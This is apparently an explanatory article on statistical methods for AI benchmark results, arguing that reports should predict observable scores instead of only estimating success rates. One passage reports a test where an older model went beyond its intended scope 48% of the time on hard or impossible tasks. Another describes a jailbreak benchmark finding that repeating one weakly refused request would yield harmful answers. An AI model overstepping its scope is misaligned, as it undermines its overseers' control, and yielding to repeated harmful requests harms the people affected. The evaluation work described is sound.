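# Judging AI benchmark results by predicting outcomes instead of estimating parameters

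## What is the difference between estimating a parameter and predicting an outcome?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. A run is one pass of a system through the items, and its score is usually the share of items the system got right. These terms vary between organisations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "trial" for a single attempt at one item and "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations.

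Suppose a system passes 8 of 10 coding tasks. An analyst can use that result to estimate the system's true success rate, and report something like "80%, give or take 25 points". Or the analyst can predict that the system will pass the next task with probability 0.75, and at least four of the next ten with probability 0.98. Nobody can observe the true success rate directly, but anyone can check the predictions by running ten more tasks.

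The preference for predictions goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose central theorem on the subject dates from 1937. The American statistician Seymour Geisser later wrote a textbook based on this approach. Billheimer (2019) summarizes the position in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility* by saying that observables are fundamental.

### Observables and parameters

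An observable is something people can see and record, such as whether a system passes a given item, its score on a rerun, or the number of failures in its next million uses. A parameter is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model, such as a long-run success rate or a latent ability.

A model's accuracy is unobserved even when its benchmark score is published. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) represents the results as a table with one row per question and one column per repeated attempt. Every cell is an observable. For each row, the paper assumes a probability that the model answers that question correctly, and finding its exact value would take infinitely many attempts. The experiments used 80 attempts per question and treated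 the resulting ranking of models as a stand-in for the true one.

A benchmark score can be used to estimate more than one parameter. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the outcome to predict is the score on a rerun of the same items, and for generalized accuracy, it is the score on a fresh set of similar items. Predicting the score on a fresh set involves extra uncertainty because the score also depends on which items are drawn. The example below uses fresh items.

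### From ten tasks to the next one

Let θ (theta) be the system's long-run success rate on tasks from a large pool. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, the probabilities the analyst assigns to the possible values of θ before seeing any results. Under a uniform prior, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the data are 8 passes and 2 failures. If the success rate is θ, the probability of any particular sequence of these results is θ⁸(1 − θ)². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values of θ are given the data. With a uniform prior, the posterior density is 495 θ⁸(1 − θ)², a Beta(9, 3) distribution. More generally, a uniform prior with s passes and f failures leads to a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) posterior, as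 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains for pass/fail benchmarks.

If the analyst knew θ, the probability of passing the next task would be θ. Since nobody knows θ, the analyst averages it over the posterior. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the probability is 9/12, or 0.75. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) derives in the same way. Under this rule, after s passes in n tasks, the next one succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). The probability is below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass and one extra failure. With 800 passes in 1,000 tasks, the prior has almost no effect, and the rule gives 0.799.

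The prediction depends on the prior. Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version of a model could serve as prior evidence about a new one. If the older version had passed 90 of 100 such tasks, and the analyst counted those results at full weight, the posterior would become Beta(99, 13) and the probability of passing the next task would rise to 0.88. The formula doesn't determine whether old results deserve full weight, so the analyst has to judge that from what is known about the two models.

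The averaging step works for any model and any future outcome:

p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The left-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of future observations after averaging over the posterior. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast it with the standard non-Bayesian shortcut of putting a single best estimate of θ into the model and predicting as if that estimate were exact.

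### Several tasks at once

For one task the shortcut does little harm. The trouble starts with several. Let K be the number of passes in m further tasks. For a fixed θ, K follows the binomial distribution, as for tosses of a biased coin. Multiplying by the posterior and integrating over θ produces the beta-binomial distribution:

P(K = k | data) = C(m, k) · B(s + k + 1, f + m − k + 1) / B(s + 1, f + 1)

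C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m tasks the system passes. B is the beta function, and B(a, b) equals (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! when a and b are positive whole numbers. The formula also applies to other counts of yes/no outcomes. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), a paper on voting, derives it for votes not yet cast.

With 8 passes in the first ten tasks and ten more to go, the most probable result is 8 passes again, at 21.9%. Nine passes have a probability of 20.7%, seven 18.2% and all ten 12.4%. A bad result of four or fewer has a probability of 6.3%. Treating 80% as the exact pass rate would put that bad result at only 0.6%, about a tenth of the Bayesian figure. Part of the gap comes from the prior, which lowers the expected pass rate from 0.80 to 0.75, but a binomial distribution with the rate fixed at 0.75 still gives only 2.0%. The rest comes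 from uncertainty about θ, which all ten future tasks share. If the first ten results overstated θ, each of the next ten tasks is more likely to fail than those results suggest, which makes a very low total more probable.

### Credible, prediction and confidence intervals

A credible interval is a range that holds a parameter with a stated posterior probability. For the Beta(9, 3) posterior, the central 95% credible interval for θ runs from 48% to 94%. A prediction interval is a range that should hold a future observable with a stated probability. For the next ten tasks, the range from 4 to 10 passes holds the result with probability 97.6%. (Five to ten would hold it with only 93.7%. Counts move in whole steps, so an exact 95% is rarely available.)

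Prediction intervals are wider than credible intervals, and the law of total variance shows by how much. For the score K/m on m further tasks,

Var(K/m) = E[θ(1 − θ)]/m + Var(θ)

where the means and variances are those under the posterior. The first term is the chance variation of the future outcomes, which would remain even if the analyst knew θ exactly. The second is the uncertainty about θ itself, and it is all that a credible interval reflects. In the example the terms are 0.0173 and 0.0144. The standard deviation is therefore 12.0 percentage points for θ and 17.8 for the score on the next ten tasks.

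For a Beta posterior that began from a uniform prior, Var(θ) equals E[θ(1 − θ)]/(n + 2), where n is the number of tasks already seen. The predictive standard deviation for the pass rate on m future tasks is √(1 + (n + 2)/m) times the posterior one. If m is very large compared with n, the factor is close to 1 and the two intervals nearly coincide. If a large benchmark is followed by another of the same size, the factor is about √2. If only one more task is coming, chance accounts for most of the predictive variance, however much testing came before. The same split between parameter uncertainty and chance applies outside pass/fail data. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) gives an example with ten normally distributed measurements of variance 1, where the variance of the next measurement is 1 + 1/11. More data would shrink the 1/11, which comes from uncertainty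 about the mean, but not the 1, which is the variance of the measurement itself.

Confidence intervals come from frequentist statistics, which assigns no probabilities to parameters. By Bowyer and colleagues' definitions, a 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability of containing θ, while a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true θ 95% of the time if the whole test were repeated many times. The procedure gives no probability that the particular interval computed contains θ. The two kinds of interval can still be numerically close. The Wilson interval, one of the frequentist methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks, runs from 49% to 94% for 8 passes in 10.

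| Interval for 8 passes in 10 | What it should contain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval (Wilson) | the success rate θ, in 95% of repeated tests | 49% to 94% |
| 95% credible interval | the success rate θ, with 95% posterior probability | 48% to 94% |
| Prediction interval, next ten tasks | the number of passes, with probability 97.6% | 4 to 10 passes |

People often read a confidence interval as a credible interval, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, but reading it as a prediction interval is a worse mistake. If a model is tested on two large, equal-sized sets of fresh items and its scores are roughly normal, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that of either score. The second score therefore falls inside the first run's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time. Someone who expects 95% will see more scores outside the interval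 than they expected and may suspect that the model has changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators in its guide to report uncertainty with measures "such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", all of which describe uncertainty about a parameter.

Intervals for parameters and intervals for outcomes also have to be tested differently. The true value of θ is unknown for real benchmark results, so to find out how often intervals for θ contain it, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results from success rates they had chosen themselves. Prediction intervals can be tested on real scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores that it has held back, and forms 80% intervals by a conformal method, which sets the width from the errors that the predictor made elsewhere. As more scores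 on each benchmark became available, the median width fell from 32.3 to 23.0 points, which is still very wide for a benchmark score. The share of held-back scores inside the intervals stayed near the intended 80%.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

If an analyst judges task outcomes to be fully independent, ten past results give no information about an eleventh. Independence means that the probability of the next pass stays the same whatever came before, so, as Fortini and Petrone stress, it rules out learning. The analyst needs the weaker judgement that the outcomes are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order. For ten exchangeable tasks, the analyst gives "eight passes, then two failures" the same probability as any other arrangement of eight passes and two failures.

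With a uniform prior on the pass rate and two tasks, the probability of two passes is 1/3, of two failures 1/3, and of one pass and one failure 1/6 in each order. The order doesn't affect the probability, but the results are not independent, because a pass on the first task raises the probability of a pass on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. Fortini and Petrone give the example of drawing balls from an urn that holds two colours in unknown proportion. The observer learns about the urn's contents from each draw and updates the prediction for the next one, even though one draw has no physical effect on another.

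De Finetti's theorem links this judgement to parameters. Suppose that a sequence of yes/no outcomes could go on without end and that the analyst judges it exchangeable. Then, with probability one, the share of passes settles down to some limit θ, and the probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes with s passes is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(θ)

where π is the probability distribution of that limit. In words: anyone who regards the outcomes as exchangeable must assign probabilities as if there were an unknown success rate, with a prior over it, and independent trials given that rate. The parameter and the prior, which the ten-task example simply assumed, here follow from a judgement about observables. For de Finetti, on Fortini and Petrone's account, parameters are an intermediate step on the way from past observable events to future ones.

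Fong and colleagues turn the argument into a computation called predictive resampling. For the ten-task example, it works like drawing from an urn that starts with nine white balls and three black ones. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Each draw simulates one more task under the rule of succession, with white for a pass. After many thousands of draws, the share of white balls barely changes, and that share is one possible value of θ. Starting again from nine and three gives a different value. The values from many repetitions follow the Beta(9, 3) posterior, by a result that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Uncertainty about the parameter is thus uncertainty about outcomes not yet seen. Estimation and prediction are therefore mathematically compatible, and Geisser's followers and other statisticians disagree about which one a report should lead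 with.

The theorem can fail for short sequences that could not be part of a longer exchangeable sequence. Suppose an analyst knows that one of two tasks has a broken marking script that fails every answer, and that the system will pass the other, but does not know which is which. The outcomes are exchangeable, but no single unknown success rate with independent trials can reproduce them, because a pass on one task rules out a pass on the other. The theorem holds approximately for long finite sequences. Fortini and Petrone also show that predictions for exchangeable outcomes converge to the observed frequencies, but this guarantee holds under the analyst's own probabilities. It does not apply if the analyst is wrong to treat the outcomes as exchangeable, perhaps because real users bring harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

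### What the predictions are for

Probabilities for observables have three uses in judging benchmark results: reporting them, checking the statistical model behind them, and scoring forecasts.

A report can give a prediction alongside the score or in place of the error bar, such as "at least four passes in the next ten tasks, with probability 0.98". Analysts can also use predictions to check a fitted model, by simulating many sets of results from it and comparing them with the real ones. If a system fails the same two of ten tasks on every rerun, but a model with one success rate for all attempts spreads the simulated failures across all ten, then the model is wrong to assume a single rate. Scoring a prediction requires only the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gave the eleventh task a 75% chance of a pass and another gave it 95%, and each is penalized by the squared distance between the forecast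 and the outcome. Their penalties are 0.06 and 0.003 if the system passes, and 0.56 and 0.90 if it fails.

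## How are AI evaluation results reported and analysed now?

AI developers publish test results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, risks and safeguards. Cards and announcements from 2026 include bare scores, comparisons with other models, judgements about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and grades in words.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains a typical pair of bare scores. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence with these figures doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters a lot for interpreting the 0%. Under a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval reaches up to 16% after 20 attempts without a violation,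 but only 0.4% after 1,000.

Developers set capability thresholds in their own safety policies and judge whether their models reach them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability such as High and Critical. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. These judgements affect who can use a model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would be more limited. Anthropic has a comparable policy and reports in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model does not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development.

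In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic grades the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A grade like this is hard to check against later events unless someone attaches a probability to it.

Even a plain score can be ambiguous. Anthropic's protective policies flagged some of the prompts that independent evaluators sent to Claude Fable 5. In the company's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, while evaluators who used the API got a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each evaluator chose between a "pure" score, which tries to isolate Fable 5's own ability, and a "practical" score, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Anyone forecasting the result of a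 rerun would need to know which kind of score it will use.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's statisticians found that most evaluation reports gave no measure of uncertainty. In early 2026, NIST wrote in the notice for its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". Statisticians have proposed several improvements.

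### Standard errors and paired tests

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic released in 2024, is the usual starting point. Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, however the individual results are distributed. For a pass rate p on N items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors. For 8 passes in 10, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points, and the interval is 80% ± 25 percentage points.

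When two systems answer the same items, the analyst compares them using the difference between their scores on each item. Suppose that, out of 100 items, both systems pass 68, system A alone passes 12 and system B alone passes 4, so A passes 80 in total and B passes 72. If the analyst treats the two totals as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 20 points, so B might be better. The paired interval, which uses the item-by-item differences, runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points and excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because hard items tend to be hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

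Miller also corrects for items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula, which adds a term to the squared standard error to account for results within a group rising and falling together. In an extreme case, a test has 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, and the system gets every question right on eight passages and every question wrong on the other two. The simple standard error is 4 percentage points, but the clustered one is 12.6, the same as for ten separate items, because the test contains only ten independent results.

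The 2025 talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommends generalized linear models, which statisticians have used for half a century and which cover nearly every variation of the problem. A narrower objection is that the central limit theorem needs large samples. Many of the most important benchmarks are small because their items are hard to write and expensive to run.

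### Small benchmarks

The interval for 8 passes in 10 ends at 105%, which is impossible for a pass rate. With 100 items, the interval also goes above 100% at 97, 98 or 99 passes. When a system passes every item, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though the true pass rate is still uncertain. For 10 passes in 10, the Wilson interval extends from 72% to 100%, and the Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior is almost the same.

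Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets for each rate at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also contained the true rate less often than they should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size.

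Much of the failure at small sizes comes from results where every item passes or every item fails, because these produce an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. If all success rates are equally likely, then all possible numbers of passes are equally likely too. With three items, two of the four possible results have this problem, so coverage can't exceed 50%. With ten items, two of the eleven do, so coverage can't exceed 82%.

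The design favours the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the success rates from a uniform distribution and used a uniform prior in the analysis, and when the two match, credible intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right average coverage. They also simulated systems that were likely to do very well or very badly while keeping the uniform prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the case against the standard formula doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

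For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small samples. Bayesian methods also handle measures that aren't simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and its misses. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models left out confidence intervals for such measures.

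### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

In the publication that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, NIST fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

In the simplest version of such a model, each system has an ability a, each item has a difficulty d, and the probability p of a correct answer satisfies

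ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A system with a = 1.4 answers an item of average difficulty (d = 0) correctly 80% of the time. Its success rate falls to 35% when d = 2 and rises to 97% when d = −2. The model is called "mixed" because it treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. The analyst estimates that distribution from the benchmark and can then calculate generalized accuracy, which is the average pass rate over all the items the distribution might produce. Item response theory, the family of models behind many school and professional exams, has the same basic structure.

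NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. If the aim is to measure benchmark accuracy, the usual interval from the simple average is too wide. For example, a system that always passes the same eight of ten items and always fails the other two will score 80% on every rerun, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 12.6 points because it allows for a different choice of items. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gives valid intervals. Running several trials per item narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further but requires extra assumptions. Some pairs of systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on GPQA-Diamond does not necessarily mean a lead on similar questions.

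The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). The models were more consistent on individual penguin questions than on individual Formal Fallacies questions, but the penguin questions differed more from one another.

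This split matters for predicting a rerun. If a system averages 83% on a hundred questions because it always passes some and always fails the rest, its rerun score will be identical. If it instead has an 83% chance of passing each question, the rerun score will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, even when the analyst knows that chance exactly. The average and its error bar are the same in both cases, despite the different forecasts.

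### Partial pooling in HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework is for results with several layers, with repeated attempts at an item, items within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain such as coding.

The central technique is partial pooling, which moves a system's estimated success rate on each benchmark towards the average of the group, and moves it furthest where there is least data. Estimating each rate separately would waste information, while assuming one rate for all benchmarks would ignore real differences. In a simplified version with normal distributions, suppose a system averages 60% across many benchmarks and its true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If it then passes 8 of 10 items on a new benchmark, the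 pooled estimate is about 66%. If it passes 800 of 1,000, the estimate is almost 80%. The method treats the benchmarks as exchangeable, so pooling makes the estimate worse if the new benchmark is unlike the rest.

Luettgau and colleagues argue for this approach partly with an example about safety thresholds. Suppose a developer decides to worry once a model answers 25% of a dangerous benchmark correctly. A score of 75% is clearly worrying, but hardly anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. A point estimate doesn't help near the threshold, so the researchers want to base the decision on probabilities. On a 100-item benchmark with a uniform prior, 24 correct answers give a 44% posterior probability that the true rate is above 25%, and 26 give 62%. The probability rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at the threshold, though the developer still has to choose the probability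 at which to act.

Luettgau and colleagues' first worked example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). These are highest-density intervals, the narrowest ranges that hold 95% of the posterior probability. A simple average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain rates. They treat the simple average as an overestimate, but it is the better forecast for another test with the same mixture of items. The midpoint is better for a test with equal numbers of coding and reasoning items.

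To decide whether two rates differ, they compare the intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, the rates differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive, and if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one, the two rates are equivalent. The coding and reasoning intervals are far apart, so in that example the rule works well. In closer cases it can mislead in both directions:

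- Suppose one system passes 80 of 100 items and another passes 68 of 100 different items. Their intervals, roughly 71% to 87% and 58% to 76%, overlap, so the rule calls the result inconclusive. Yet the posterior probability that the first system has the higher success rate is 97%.
- Suppose one system passes 5 of 10 items and another passes 650 of 1,000. The interval for the first, 23% to 77%, contains the whole interval for the second, 62% to 68%. The rule calls the systems equivalent, although their true rates could differ by 40 points.

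The second problem is more serious for safety work, because an evaluator could make two systems look equivalent by testing one of them less. Bowyer and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating the posterior distribution of the difference.

The hierarchical model doesn't always change the conclusion. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, it put GPT-4o ahead on the same two as ordinary t-tests did. The choice of statistical model made more difference on GAIA, whose questions an AI agent answers by searching the web and reasoning over several steps. They collected 11,650 results from four AI models on its 165 tasks, and on most tasks a model either passed or failed every attempt. The results were overdispersed, meaning that they varied more than a binomial model with a common success rate allows, and a beta-binomial model fitted better.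 This model has the same formula as the predictive distribution for the next ten tasks, but here the spread of the beta distribution represents real differences between tasks as well as the analyst's uncertainty.

They chose between these models with WAIC, a criterion that estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. They also list posterior predictive checks among the ways to examine a model, but say these are "not covered here". The software now includes one, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Checkers*, a page of the software's documentation. It plots the observed data against predictions from the fitted model, using 500 simulated samples by default. The user looks at the plot and approves or rejects it, whereas the checks on the fitting algorithm mostly pass or fail automatically, based on numerical thresholds.

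A follow-up presented in 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a bootstrap over clusters of items, and hierarchical Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure of the data gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between models that didn't exist. The cluster bootstrap accounted for this structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

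That stability is useful when one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Partial pooling and priors keep estimates stable when data are scarce, whether or not the estimates are accurate. A better test would be to fit each method to a small part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest.

Work outside the Bayesian tradition also accounts for layers of variation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, finds that a bootstrap over individual attempts greatly understates uncertainty because it leaves out variation between scenarios and between configurations of the environment. It proposes resampling scenarios within each application, then configurations, then attempts.

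### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, focus on the randomness of a system's answers to a fixed set of prompts. They use a separate Beta posterior for each prompt's pass rate and combine the posteriors into whatever summary the evaluator needs. They calculate the average pass rate, the number of prompts with a pass rate above some level, and the pass rate on the worst prompt.

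The worst prompt matters most when a single failure can do serious harm. A test of GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, found a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker who repeats that request would get a harmful answer on nearly every attempt, which an average refusal rate would not show.

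In Kher and colleagues' GAIA example, an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run. After repeated attempts, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six. They conclude that a single run overstates reliability, which is certainly true if one treats each pass as proof of a reliable skill. But the two figures measure different things, since 17 is the number of observed passes and six is the number of questions with a high pass rate. It is also hard to show that a pass rate is above 90%. With a uniform prior, even ten passes in ten attempts give only a 69% probability that it is.

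The single run scored 63%, while the posterior for the average pass rate centred on 54%, with a 95% credible interval that excluded 63%. But that interval describes the average over endless repetitions, and the score of one run varies much more. If every question had a 54% pass rate, the number of correct answers in a run would average 14.6 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the single run's 17 would be an ordinary result. Real differences between questions would narrow that spread somewhat. Some of the gap may also come from the decoding method. The single run used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, while the repeated attempts used random sampling.

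Because repeated attempts are expensive, Kher and colleagues always run the prompt they expect to reduce the uncertainty in the summary most, then update its posterior before choosing again. When the summary was the number of prompts above a threshold, this took 43–44% fewer attempts on the two agentic benchmarks than cycling through all the prompts in turn. On JailbreakBench it saved almost no attempts at a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly every prompt almost every time.

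Pass rates also depend on who or what marks the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a language model often does the marking in automated evaluations. If the marker's judgements vary from one attempt to the next, the estimated pass rate reflects both the system being tested and the marker.

### Conclusions about parameters

Most of these methods, Bayesian or not, lead to a conclusion about something that nobody can observe.

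| Method | Quantity in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Miller's paired test | difference between two true accuracies |
| Bowyer and colleagues | success rate, or difference between success rates |
| NIST | accuracy over all similar questions |
| Luettgau and colleagues | success rate for each domain, effect of reasoning effort |
| Kher and colleagues | number of prompts with a pass rate above a threshold |

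Readers can mistake the Bayesian conclusions for forecasts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that one model outperforms another, meaning the probability that its success rate is higher. That probability can be higher than the model's chance of winning the next test. Suppose that system A passes 8 of 10 tasks and system B passes 6 of 10 different tasks. With uniform priors, the probability that A has the higher success rate is 82%. If each system then takes ten new tasks of its own, A has a 67% chance of scoring higher, B has a 21% chance, and there is a 12% chance of a tie.

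Disputes about parameters can also be hard to settle. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the variation in agents' scores among models, tasks and the software around the model. On several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the variance between models includes zero, so the data are consistent with no real difference between the models. One method attributes 40–57% of the variation to particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, while a Bayesian analysis attributes 1–11% to this. The paper favours the Bayesian figures and suggests that uneven clusters in the data distort the others. No further test can measure the true share directly, but comparing each method's predictions with the results of new runs could show which description is closer.

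Predictions already have a supporting role in some analyses, such as in choosing between models with WAIC and in the HiBayES software's predictive plot. A few projects go further and aim to predict the observable score itself. *HSPR* (2026) describes a Bayesian method for estimating a software agent's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. The evaluation covers 133 agent configurations and measures the error in percentage points against the agents' actual scores.

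## What would a benchmark report based on prediction say?

Suppose model A passes 40 of 50 coding tasks and model B passes 36. A leaderboard would show 80% and 72%, perhaps with error bars. To report predictions instead, an analyst first has to decide which future result to predict, because the forecasts for a rerun of the same tasks, a run on new tasks and a single new task can be very different.

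### Model A on 50 fresh tasks

With a uniform prior, 40 passes and 10 failures give a Beta(41, 11) posterior for A's success rate. Its mean is 78.8%, its standard deviation is 5.6 percentage points, and its central 95% credible interval runs from 67% to 89%.

The beta-binomial formula turns this posterior into probabilities for the number of passes on 50 fresh tasks from the same source. The most probable result is another 40, but its probability is 9.9%. The probability of 31 to 46 passes, or 62% to 92%, is 95.6%. The predictive standard deviation is 8.0 percentage points, which is √(1 + 52/50), or 1.43, times the posterior standard deviation.

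### Three comparisons of A and B

Suppose first that the two models took different sets of 50 tasks. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.35, meaning that a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 35% of the time if the two success rates were equal. The posterior probability that A has the higher success rate is 0.82. If each model takes 50 new tasks of its own, the probability is 0.71 that A scores higher, 0.23 that B does, and 0.05 that they tie.

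All three figures come from the same 100 results. People often misread the p-value as the probability that A is better. The 0.82 is the probability that A has the higher success rate, and as with the ten-task results earlier, it is higher than A's chance of winning the next test, which is 0.71. With 500 fresh tasks each, that chance would rise to 0.81.

Most benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so the results on each task matter. Suppose both models pass the same 34 of the 50 tasks, A alone passes 6, B alone passes 2, and both fail 8. The totals are still 40 and 36, but the comparison depends on the eight tasks that only one model passes.

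Eight disagreements in 50 tasks would be typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that when two models have similar scores, the variance of their item-by-item difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. For pass/fail items, that variance nearly equals the share of items on which the models disagree. At 80% accuracy, that share would be about 16%, or 8 tasks in 50.

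A Bayesian analysis of paired results needs a prior over four outcomes: both pass, only A passes, only B passes, neither passes. A Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, can do this. Giving each outcome half a count keeps the prior for each model's own success rate uniform, so the forecasts for A alone don't change. The comparisons do:

| Statement | Different tasks | Same tasks |
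|---|---|---|
| p-value, normal approximation | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| p-value, exact test | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Probability that A's success rate is higher | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Probability that A scores higher on 50 fresh tasks | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The 0.81 figure applies only if both models take the same fresh tasks. The two exact tests (Fisher's test for different tasks, the sign test for shared ones) show how rough the normal approximation is with so few results.

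The gap between the models is less impressive for someone with one task to do. The paired analysis gives a 12.5% chance that only A passes a new task and a 4.8% chance that only B does. The other 83% of the time, both pass or both fail, so the choice of model doesn't affect the result.

### Fresh tasks or the same tasks again?

The forecasts so far have been for new tasks. If the analyst runs A again on the same 50 tasks, the forecast depends on how consistent A is on each task, which the analyst can't measure from a single run.

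If A always passes the same 40 tasks and fails the other 10, it will score exactly 40 on every rerun. If B is equally consistent, A will beat B every time. If A instead has the same chance of passing every task, the forecast for a rerun is the same as for new tasks.

Wang's analysis separates the two sources of variation. If pᵢ is the model's chance of passing item i, and p is the average of these chances, then

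p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Wang calls the first term on the right "data variance" because it comes from the choice of items. The second, "prediction variance," comes from the model giving different answers to the same item. ("Prediction" here means a model's answer, as is usual in machine learning, not a forecast of its score.) Scores on fresh items vary for both reasons, but scores on a rerun of the same items vary only for the second.

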